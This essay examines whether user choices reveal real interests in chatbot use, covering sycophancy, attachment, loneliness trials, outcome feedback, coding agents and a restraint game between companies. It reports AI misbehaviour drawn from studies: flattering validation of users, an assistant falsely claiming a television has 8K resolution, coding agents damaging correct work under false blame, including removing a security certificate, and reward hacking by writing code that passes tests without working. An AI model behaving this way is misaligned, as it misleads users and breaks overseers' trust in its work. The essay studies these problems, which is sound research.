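OpenAI could run a second test using data from August 2025, when GPT-5 took several days to reach everyone and each account lost GPT-4o as the new model arrived. It could check whether paying users who lost GPT-4o first cancelled more often in those days than those who still had it. The comparison would be fair only if the order of the rollout was unrelated to how likely users were to cancel, and the result would also reflect dislike of GPT-5 itself.

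If many users cancelled in both months, OpenAI faced commercial pressure both times and accepted a loss the second time. If few cancelled in either month, OpenAI restored a model with known safety problems mainly because of a few days of bad publicity, and lost very little when it later retired the model.

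## Does what users choose show what they want on reflection?

Ratings, return visits and subscriptions record what people choose, but people sometimes choose things they don't want on reflection. Two hypothetical users illustrate the problem. Ana, whose husband died in the spring, talks to a warm chatbot for an hour every night and tells her friends she is glad to have it. Ben pressed thumbs-up when a chatbot praised his business plan, then invested $20,000 and lost it. He wishes the chatbot had warned him. Both would look like satisfied customers in the company's data.

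Revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want, and by that standard the company served Ana and Ben equally well. But it failed Ben if we judge by reflective interest, which is what a person would endorse after informed thought, including about later effects. We would need to know more about Ana to judge whether the company served her reflective interest.

### What choices can and can't reveal

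Revealed preference is appealing mainly because nobody else decides what is good for the user. A company can see that Ana prefers the chatbot to television without understanding grief. People also spend time or money on what they choose, so their choices can be a more reliable sign of what they prefer than their survey answers.

But a choice is good evidence of what someone wants only under certain conditions. The person must know what they are choosing, and Ben didn't, because he thought he was getting an honest opinion. Their wants must be fairly stable and not created by what they are choosing. They also need real alternatives. If Ana would otherwise be alone at eleven at night, her choice shows that she prefers the chatbot to being alone, but not that she prefers it to company.

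The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that even a well-informed person's choices can't reveal her welfare, because people also act on commitments. Someone might cancel ChatGPT in solidarity with the users who lost GPT-4o, even though ChatGPT is still the best tool for her work. A company that read her cancellation as dissatisfaction with the product would be wrong, because she acted on principle.

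Choices can also be compulsive. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), pointed out that people have wants about their own wants. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. When he takes the drug, his choice reveals his stronger desire but not the one he wants to act on. Some chatbot users describe a similar conflict. Many of the teenagers in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) wanted to cut down on companion chatbots and asked others how to do it. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive use and found symptoms that match those in research on addiction. These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is,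 because the researchers looked for people who had it.

Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is glad to have his craving but would take the drug even if he weren't. So Ana's endorsement is strong evidence about what she wants, but it doesn't prove that she could stop if she changed her mind.

### Whose reflection counts

The main objection to reflective interest is that it is hypothetical. Somebody has to say what Ana would endorse after informed thought, and that person can easily mistake their own values for hers. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that rulers who claim to know people's "real" selves can ignore what people actually say and claim to be freeing them.

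The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a partial solution in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They keep choice as the standard, but describe each choice by both the options available and the circumstances, such as the time of day or which option is the default. They consider one option better for a person than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the choice changes with the circumstances, the method doesn't rank the two options. But if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options in some circumstances, an analyst may exclude the choices made in those circumstances.

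This method works well for Ben, who mistook praise for an honest assessment. We can discount his thumbs-up without guessing at his deeper values. The method works less well for someone who chooses an hour of chat at night and wishes at noon that she had gone to bed. She understands her options both times, so the method can't determine which preference should count. Anyone who favours the noon preference needs a separate reason for doing so.

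### A model of a divided user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a company that wants only to make users happy can still go wrong by trusting their choices. They model a user of an online feed as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the latest item, and if it likes the item, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to visit at all, taking the impulsive self's habits into account.

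In a chatbot, an item could be one exchange of messages. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an exchange to the deliberate self, for as long as it is interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth spent elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each exchange, that the deliberate self is still interested.
- p is the chance that the impulsive self wants one more.

The expected length of a visit, T, and its expected net benefit to the deliberate self, S, are

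T = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

S = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p · W / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the exchanges the deliberate self wants, with a gain to that self of v − W from each. The second covers the extra exchanges that follow out of impulse, from which the deliberate self gains nothing and loses W each time. If S would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

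Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the deliberate self wants five exchanges on average. The company can't see S. It tries changes that raise p by making the chatbot harder to leave. In the last column, the same changes also make each exchange more valuable, so v = 2 + 0.8p.

| p | Exchanges per visit | Benefit if v stays at 2 | Benefit if v rises with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
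| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 | 0 |

If v stays at 2, visits double in length while the benefit falls from 5 to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this result is general. When a company can change only p, the setting that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit. If the company raises p any further, the user suddenly quits. Longer visits can also come from better answers. If q rose to 0.9 while p stayed at zero, visits would also last 10 exchanges, but the benefit would be 10. The company couldn't tell from visit length alone whether the user's benefit was 10 or 0.

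Warmth may be closer to the case in the last column. A moderate amount could make conversations both better and harder to leave, in which case the benefit would peak at p = 0.5, well before visit length does.

The model fits chatbots less well than feeds. A chatbot user has to write the next message, which gives the deliberate self a chance to step in, though an answer that ends with a tempting offer may work like a video that plays automatically. The model also doesn't describe Ben, who used the chatbot briefly and whose problem was a false belief, not an inner conflict. Finally, Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that only the deliberate self's benefit counts. Someone who thinks the pleasure of the moment matters too would get different results.

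### How people rate advice they have acted on

Ben's kind of regret shows up in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, lead a user to adopt value judgements that aren't their own, or have the chatbot take over personal decisions, for example by writing a break-up message word for word.

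Severe cases were rare, and Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Sycophantic validation was the most common way in which the chatbot distorted beliefs. Users usually asked for these responses, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom pushed back.

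To see whether users liked these conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three types. But the share was below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its value judgements. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, and then wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

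This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of choice and reflection, because the researchers compared different conversations instead of having the same people rate twice. They also often identified people who had acted against their own values by the regret they expressed, and people who express regret are likely to press thumbs-down. We therefore can't infer from the drop what share of people who follow a chatbot's advice regret it. That share could be low, but it could also be high, since most people who regret a decision have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

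More troublingly, users who had adopted a distorted belief, some of whom ended relationships or lost money because of it, still rated the conversations above average. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. A later rating can reveal a mistake only if the user has discovered it.

Companies don't have to follow raw user ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among up to 32 candidate answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. This left the share of disempowering answers roughly unchanged. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were more favourable to such answers than the preference model was.

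### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Ana's case raises the different question of whether people keep wanting a friendly chatbot after they have stopped enjoying it much. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user's life. This is an attempt to build a relationship, which goes beyond a warm tone and is different from sycophancy.

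In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the friendlier versions slightly less engaging and the colder ones more so. They rated both equally helpful throughout. A company that trained on first impressions would correctly conclude that people preferred friendliness, but would overestimate its lasting appeal almost threefold.

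Over the same weeks, signs of attachment grew. The researchers measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt when the conversations ended, and this measure rose by about 2 points a week overall, slightly faster with the friendlier versions. People who had used those versions also scored 6 points higher on interest in seeking AI companionship in future. Yet they felt less connected and understood over the weeks, and a month of friendly conversation had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being.

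Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. That figure includes people who talked to the cold versions. The friendlier versions produced one extra case for every 23 people (about 4 percentage points), and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters. Wanting and liking rose or fell together in 63% of participants, so for most people the desire to continue was a reasonable guide to enjoyment.

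"Dependency" may also be too strong a word. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad to lose something that was good for them. The participants had agreed to talk every weekday, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone would have kept coming back without enjoying it.

In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, participants felt more understood over time, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Perhaps agreement stays appealing for longer than professed friendship does. If so, tracking users' satisfaction over time would be less useful for detecting flattery than for detecting friendliness.

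As the preferred-level model predicts, engagement and attachment peaked about halfway between the AI's normal manner and its friendliest version. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was only about a quarter of the way to the friendliest version, so companies still had a commercial reason to make their models friendlier.

### Loneliness with and without the chatbot

If people's choices reflected their interests, those who chose to use a chatbot most should be doing at least as well as others. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal,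 impersonal or free conversation.

Heavy use was still linked to both loneliness and dependence after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels, and heavy users also socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more talkative. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether an average user would have been better off without one.

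The results for the factors the researchers controlled are mixed. People who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. People used the expressive voice most, at about six minutes a day compared with four for text. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with the expressive voice were less dependent. That comparison may make the expressive voice look better than it is, because the voice made people talk for longer and the comparison leaves out any effect of that extra use.

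A newer trial avoids the problem of self-selected use by taking AI away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*) recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked the chatbot. The difference in loneliness persisted among those who answered a survey two weeks later. Mood and general well-being didn't change.

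This is good evidence that daily use had a small social cost, which users may not have considered when they chose to use ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that they would give the product up on reflection. After the block ended, the people who had been blocked said they used AI less than the other group did, but the usage records that some of them shared show no clear difference. The effect can't have come mainly from flattery or companionship, because only 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships and personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues also found no link between how long people used AI each day and how much less lonely they felt without it, which fits poorly with the idea that heavy use caused the loneliness in the earlier trial.

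Some people benefit from using a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which college students who received a wellness companion improved more in emotional and general well-being than students who didn't. The study is a poor guide to general chatbots because developers built the companion to improve well-being, but it does show that people can have good reasons to keep talking to a chatbot.

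### Four ways to measure reflective interest

To find out what its users would endorse on reflection, a company could ask them again later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly defines reflective endorsement as how far people still support a course of events when they judge it by their preferences at the end. The result depends on when the company asks. Ben would have praised the advice after a week but condemned it after a year. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes users like him, who lost motivation and doubted their work after realising that their confidence rested on flattery.

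Delayed ratings also miss people who don't reply. Suppose 30 of 100 users regret following some advice, and 20% of them answer a later survey, compared with 40% of the others. The company gets 6 regretful replies and 28 contented ones, and concludes that 18% regret it when the true figure is 30%. Still, delayed ratings are cheap and don't always reflect badly on a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised chatbots, people who had one reported no more regret about what they had shared or decided than the other participants did. Ana might well give her chatbot the same high rating after six months, which would count in its favour.

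A second measure is how much people would pay to limit their own use. A company could ask Ana whether she would rather have a 20-minute nightly limit for a month, or no limit and $5. If the company acts on a random sample of people's answers, she has a reason to answer truthfully. Choosing the limit would mean she wants to want the chatbot less, which is close to Frankfurt's idea. Refusing it even for free would suggest she doesn't, or that she hasn't noticed a problem. This measure wouldn't help in Ben's case, because he didn't use the chatbot too much. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who would accept $40 a week to go without AI, so their trial excluded those who valued it most, perhaps including people like Ana.

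Choices made in advance would help in both cases. Ana could decide at noon how long she wants to talk that night. Ben could choose between encouragement and the strongest objections before showing the chatbot his plan. If he asked for objections and then gave a thumbs-up to praise, the company would know that the thumbs-up was a poor guide to what he wanted. But people can misjudge how they will feel. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, participants underestimated how much a chatbot would relieve their loneliness. People choosing in advance might therefore undervalue companionship, even though choosing early protects them from impulse.

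Finally, a company could bring together a panel of users, give them evidence about later effects and time to discuss it, and ask which behaviour they would want as the default. A panel that saw Ben's conversation alongside its outcome would probably ask for a more critical answer. It would be much less reliable about Ana, since few members might be bereaved. Whoever writes the briefing can also influence the result. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes an individual alternative, in which a language model guides each user through reflection and learns that person's preferences. That avoids imposing the majority's values, but a sycophantic model could help people justify what they already do.

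Delayed ratings and advance choices are most useful for advice like Ben's, where the mistake is in a particular answer. For nightly use like Ana's, a company would learn more from advance choices and from offering a limit. If Ana, asked at noon, chose to spend the same hour with the chatbot that she spends at night, refused a free limit and was still glad of the chatbot six months later, the company would have little evidence that her choice doesn't reflect what she wants. Anyone who still said she should stop would need evidence of harm she had overlooked, or would be relying on their own view of how people should grieve.

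## Does seeing the outcome of advice reduce the demand for flattery?

Ben lost $20,000 after a chatbot praised his business plan. He found out that the praise was wrong, so he may cancel his subscription and warn his friends. People who never find out that a chatbot's praise was wrong have no reason to do either.

Whether flattery hurts a company in the market may depend on outcome feedback, which is information about whether advice or work turned out to be right. In a verifiable domain such as programming, where users can check the result with reasonable effort, flattery should damage a company's reputation, but it should do the company no harm where users never learn the outcome. If this hypothesis is right, those who think the market rewards flattery and those who think it limits flattery could both be correct about different subjects.

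### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify products by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which buyers can't judge even after using them. Their typical example was repair services, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). A driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

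A chatbot's answers can belong to any of these types, depending on the request.

| Request | How the user could learn whether the answer was good | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Run the program, which takes minutes | Experience good |
| Investment advice | Wait months or years, then separate the advice from luck | Experience good with a late and noisy result |
| Medical advice | See whether the symptoms pass, though many pass untreated | Mostly a credence good |
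| Relationship advice | See how the other person reacts, but never how they would have reacted to a different approach | Credence good |
| Praise for a poem | Ask editors or other readers, who may disagree with each other | Credence good |

Whether a later outcome can prove praise for a poem wrong depends on what the writer wants. If the writer only wants encouragement, the praise provides it immediately, and no later outcome could prove it wrong.

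Competition doesn't necessarily protect buyers of credence goods. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) model a competitive market whose customers can't assess the service they need before or after buying it, and prove that such a market has no equilibrium without fraud. This supports the half of the hypothesis about users who never learn. But we can't use the model to predict how much flattery to expect, because customers would resent a mechanic's fraud if they understood it, whereas people enjoy a chatbot's flattery.

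### Agreeing with people who want the truth

Businesses can gain from agreeing with their customers even when customers care only about accuracy. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows this in a model of newspapers. Readers who are unsure how good a newspaper is think better of it when its reports match their existing beliefs. This is rational because a reader who is right more often than not should expect an accurate newspaper to agree with them more often than an inaccurate one does. Newspapers therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs to build a reputation for quality, even though this can leave everyone worse off.

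The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. In an invented example, a user thinks her business plan has a 60% chance of being sound. She also thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or ordinary (right 70% of the time). An excellent chatbot would call the plan sound with probability 0.6, and an ordinary one that reports honestly would do so with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. If she hears "sound", her estimate of the chance that the chatbot is excellent rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.54), or 53%. If she hears "unsound", it falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.46), or 47%. A company with an ordinary chatbot therefore gains a little standing with her if the chatbot says "sound" when it has judged the plan unsound.

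Feedback changes this calculation. If the user learns that the verdict was wrong, she knows the chatbot isn't excellent. If she learns that it was right, she puts the chance of excellence at 1 / (1 + 0.7), or 59%. When an ordinary chatbot assesses the plan as unsound, the plan really is unsound 61% of the time. Reporting the assessment therefore leads to an average reputation of 0.61 × 59% = 36%, and hiding it to 0.39 × 59% = 23%. If μ is the chance that she learns the outcome, candour is better for the company's reputation when

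0.36μ + 0.47(1 − μ) > 0.23μ + 0.53(1 − μ)

This holds once μ is above roughly one third. The threshold depends heavily on the user's initial confidence, and rises to about 58% if she starts out 65% sure of her plan. Candour is hardest to sustain with users who are already fairly confident, and they may need it most.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also conclude that competition between independently owned news outlets can reduce bias. A chatbot user can similarly ask a second chatbot, but that helps only if the two chatbots' errors are independent. If both models learned from similar ratings, she may get the same answer from both, that her plan is sound.

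### How much a user learns from one failure

Now suppose that the user suspects flattery. A chatbot has just given her a favourable verdict, and she thinks it equally likely that the chatbot is candid or a flatterer. Favourable verdicts from a candid chatbot prove right 80% of the time, and those from a flatterer 50% of the time. If this one proves wrong, Bayes' rule gives

P(candid | failure) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

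One observed failure thus lowers the chance of candour from 50% to about 29%. A success would have raised it to 62%. Each failure multiplies the odds of candour by 0.4, and each success by 1.6.

The user can identify a flatterer quickly only if she sees the outcomes of its advice. Half of a flatterer's favourable verdicts fail, so if she sees every outcome, she will see the first failure after two verdicts on average. If she sees one outcome in ten, it will take 20 verdicts on average. To become 95% sure that the chatbot is a flatterer, she would typically need to see about 13 outcomes. At one important question a week, that would take about three months if she sees every outcome, and about two and a half years, or 130 verdicts, if she sees a tenth of them.

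She learns even more slowly when outcomes are noisy, as in investment, where even a candid adviser is often wrong. If a candid adviser's favourable verdicts prove right only 60% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that hers is candid only to 44%. She would need to observe about 144 outcomes to reach the same certainty, and by then the company would have replaced the model several times.

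Excuses can stop her from learning altogether. Suppose she counts every success but ignores half of the failures, blaming them on bad luck or other people. With the original figures of 80% and 50%, the successes and the remaining failures then cancel out almost exactly as evidence, and she never finds out. Such excuses are easy to find in a quarrel. If the chatbot drafts an apology to her sister and it goes badly, she can blame her sister, and a sycophantic chatbot will probably agree.

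### Coding agents that comply too readily

If the hypothesis is right, flattery should be least common in programming. Programmers do notice bad answers. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that in a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46% said they didn't trust AI output, and 66% named answers that were "almost right but not quite" as their top frustration. The share with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 70% to 60%. But these complaints are about errors, and excessive agreement is only one possible cause of errors.

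Researchers have found plenty of sycophancy in coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands themselves. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, running in OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, on 60 small, clean Java projects. A simulated developer asked each agent ten times in a row to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does), but never said what to change or why.

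Most of the improvement came in the first round, but the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. In the worst case, an agent's edits before it first stopped added up to 31 times the size of the original program. Agents also resumed editing after declaring the work finished. Giving one model more time to reason didn't solve the problem.

Some of this is obedience rather than flattery, since a person who asks for changes ten times presumably wants them, and the researchers deliberately chose a demanding user. But the experiment points to a weakness in the hypothesis. Programmers can easily check whether a program runs, but the quality of its code is closer to a credence good. Rewritten code can pass every test and still be harder to maintain, which the developer may discover only months later.

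Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested how 14 models respond to false blame when acting as agents. In each of the 365 tasks, the agent received a message, file or other sign that wrongly blamed correct work for a problem. The agent couldn't access the system containing the evidence that would settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information. In one case, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. The agent recognised that removing the certificate's settings would disable secure connections, but removed them anyway.

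The worst model damaged correct work in 60% of its runs, and stronger models often did so after finding evidence that the work was correct. This fits the idea that models give in when nobody can check the claim. But Mao and colleagues deliberately left out tasks in which the agent could check, so we can't tell how much checking would have helped. In their tests, an automatic safeguard that used warning signs from the agent's behaviour reduced the damage by 74%, and a company could add one without waiting for customers to complain.

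Neither experiment measured which agent the developers would rather use. The closest evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where bad advice could cost people money and participants slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot. But that experiment varied the chatbot, not the feedback. In a direct test, researchers would tell half the participants how their decisions had turned out, then ask everyone which chatbot they wanted to keep.

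### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Even people who see results every day can be wrong about whether a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools.

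| | Effect of allowing AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers could run their code, and other programmers reviewed most of it, so they had good feedback on whether it worked. But they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Relationship advice has the same problem, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. The trial did not study flattery, but it suggests that customers can stay satisfied with a product that makes them worse off, even when the work can be checked.

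The slowdown may be out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second trial with 57 developers that began in August 2025. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both margins of error include zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part.

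There is still reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

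METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that they adjusted their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, although they may have overcorrected or done different work from the other groups. If so, people can learn from outcomes that others have measured, and published tests of chatbots' advice could partly make up for the feedback that individual users lack.

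### Rating advice after the outcome

A company can also use outcomes in training. Someone who rates advice on the spot is predicting how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. A shopping assistant that falsely says a television has 8K resolution gets a good rating from a customer who hasn't yet unpacked it. To avoid this, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collects the rating only after a model has simulated what the customer would do and what would happen next. A false claim can still change what the customer buys, but not the television's resolution, so training no longer rewards it.

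The researchers trained one version of Llama 3 8B on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings. They then tested both versions with 200 people, who had to choose products that met a given requirement. Participants rated the service once after deciding and again after those who bought a product had learned whether it met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
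|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The honest assistant scored almost as high on immediate satisfaction as the pleasing one. A company that looked only at the first row would see no reason to choose it and little reason to avoid it. After participants saw the outcome, the honest assistant scored more than a full point higher. This is the best evidence here that outcomes can turn people against a pleasing adviser, though each participant used only one version and didn't choose between them.

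The conditions were unusually favourable because the product either met the requirement or didn't, participants found out within minutes, and they were not spending their own money. The ratings used in training came from another language model playing the customer. To train a chatbot on relationship advice this way, a company would need a model that could predict how, for example, a user's sister would respond to a particular message after a quarrel. If that model had only the user's account of the quarrel, its predictions could be as one-sided as the chatbot's advice.

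A model can also learn to pass the check without doing the job. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests might write a program that returns the expected answers but fails on other inputs. Similarly, if a company surveys customers a week after they receive advice, training will favour advice that still looks good then. In Liang and colleagues' simulations, showing the evaluator part of the outcome narrowed the gap between satisfaction and real benefit, and showing all of it aligned the two.

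### From code to personal advice

A model that learns candour in one area may not be candid in another. Hindsight training on shopping barely changed the sycophancy rate of Liang and colleagues' model on a general test. The rate was 68.5% before the training and 66.7% after it, compared with 70% after training on immediate ratings. *PARROT* (2025) describes a similar finding from Syco-bench, which has separate tests for whether a model takes the user's side, mirrors their views, judges work differently depending on whose it is, and accepts delusions. The correlations between the tests were below 0.3, so a model's score on one explains less than a tenth of the variation in another.

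Claude's sycophancy also varies by subject. Anthropic sorted 37,657 guidance conversations into nine subjects. Its grader found sycophancy in 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), compared with 25% of those about relationships. The hypothesis predicts high rates in both subjects, because users can rarely check the answers. But the grader may also have counted ordinary respect for someone's faith as sycophancy, and users' pushback may explain part of the relationship figure.

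Users may not allow for this variation. Suppose a user at first thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be candid or a flatterer, and then sees five of its favourable verdicts on her code prove right. With the earlier figures of 80% and 50%, she should now be about 91% sure that it is candid about code. If she is then just as sure that it is candid about her marriage, its record on code will have made its flattery about her marriage more convincing.

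## Can one company hold back when rivals sell warmth?

A company may know that a more candid chatbot would serve its users better but still fear losing them to a rival. Unilateral restraint is a company's decision to leave out an engaging feature that its rivals may still offer. Whether this restraint can last depends on how much a company gains by being the only one to offer warmth, and on the downsides of offering it.

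### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies offer similar chatbots. Each can hold back or sell warmth, including features meant to make people attached to the product, such as a virtual partner. The table shows their yearly profits in invented units.

| | B restrains | B sells warmth |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| **A sells warmth** | A 12, B 6 | A 7, B 7 |

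If B restrains, A earns 12 by selling warmth and 10 by restraining. If B sells warmth, A earns 7 by selling it too and 6 by restraining. A therefore earns more by selling warmth whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sell warmth and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had restrained. They split the same users as before but now pay for longer conversations and more complaints.

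Now suppose that lawsuits, fines or lost trust cost any company that sells warmth 3 units. Restraint then earns a company more whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the company earns 10 by holding back too and 9 by selling warmth. If the rival sells warmth, those figures are 6 and 4.

The effect of a penalty depends on its size and on which companies face it. A penalty of 1.5 would leave one company selling warmth and the other holding back, because selling warmth would be more profitable only if the rival held back. If A alone faces the penalty of 3, perhaps because it is better known and attracts more lawsuits, A holds back and earns 6 while B sells warmth and earns 12. A penalty that reaches only the most prominent company can therefore move the harm to a rival without ending it.

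Companies may also restrain without any penalty if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each promises to restrain as long as the other does, and to sell warmth forever if the other ever breaks the promise. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Restraining forever is worth 10 / (1 − δ). Breaking the promise is worth 12 now and 7 in every later period, or 12 + 7δ / (1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

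δ ≥ (12 − 10) / (12 − 7) = 0.4

If a period is three months, almost any established company is patient enough. But the rival has to notice the breach, and extra flattery is much harder to spot than a price cut. If noticing takes n periods, the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.4. A start-up with an even chance of surviving each year has a yearly δ of 0.5 at most, so it would keep the promise only if its rival noticed a breach within about 16 months. Cooperation isn't guaranteed even then, because if each company expects the other to sell warmth, both will. Agreeing openly on restraint could also break competition law.

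The model leaves out newcomers that have promised nothing, customers who prefer a restrained product, and the harm to users. Its most doubtful assumption is the figure of 12. If people already get as much validation as they like, as Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests, a company gains nothing by adding more and there is no dilemma. Companies are probably more tempted to offer companionship and erotica, which some people clearly want and many chatbots don't provide.

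### Companies that held back

In October 2025 Character.AI, an American app on which people talk to invented characters and simulated celebrities, announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Families had sued over the suicide and self-harm of teenagers who used the app. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators but didn't mention the lawsuits (Harrison Dupré, *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*). Two months earlier, its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had told Wired that his six-year-old daughter loved the app. The company held back after it was threatened with a penalty, as the second version of the game would predict.

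It is hard to tell how much the ban hurt the company's business. The company claimed nearly 20 million monthly users in March 2026, according to ABC Color's *Character.AI* (2026), and had about 12 million when it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. But the March figure dates from more than three months after the ban took effect on 25 November, so the later fall may have had other causes. User and revenue figures from just before and after the ban would be much more informative.

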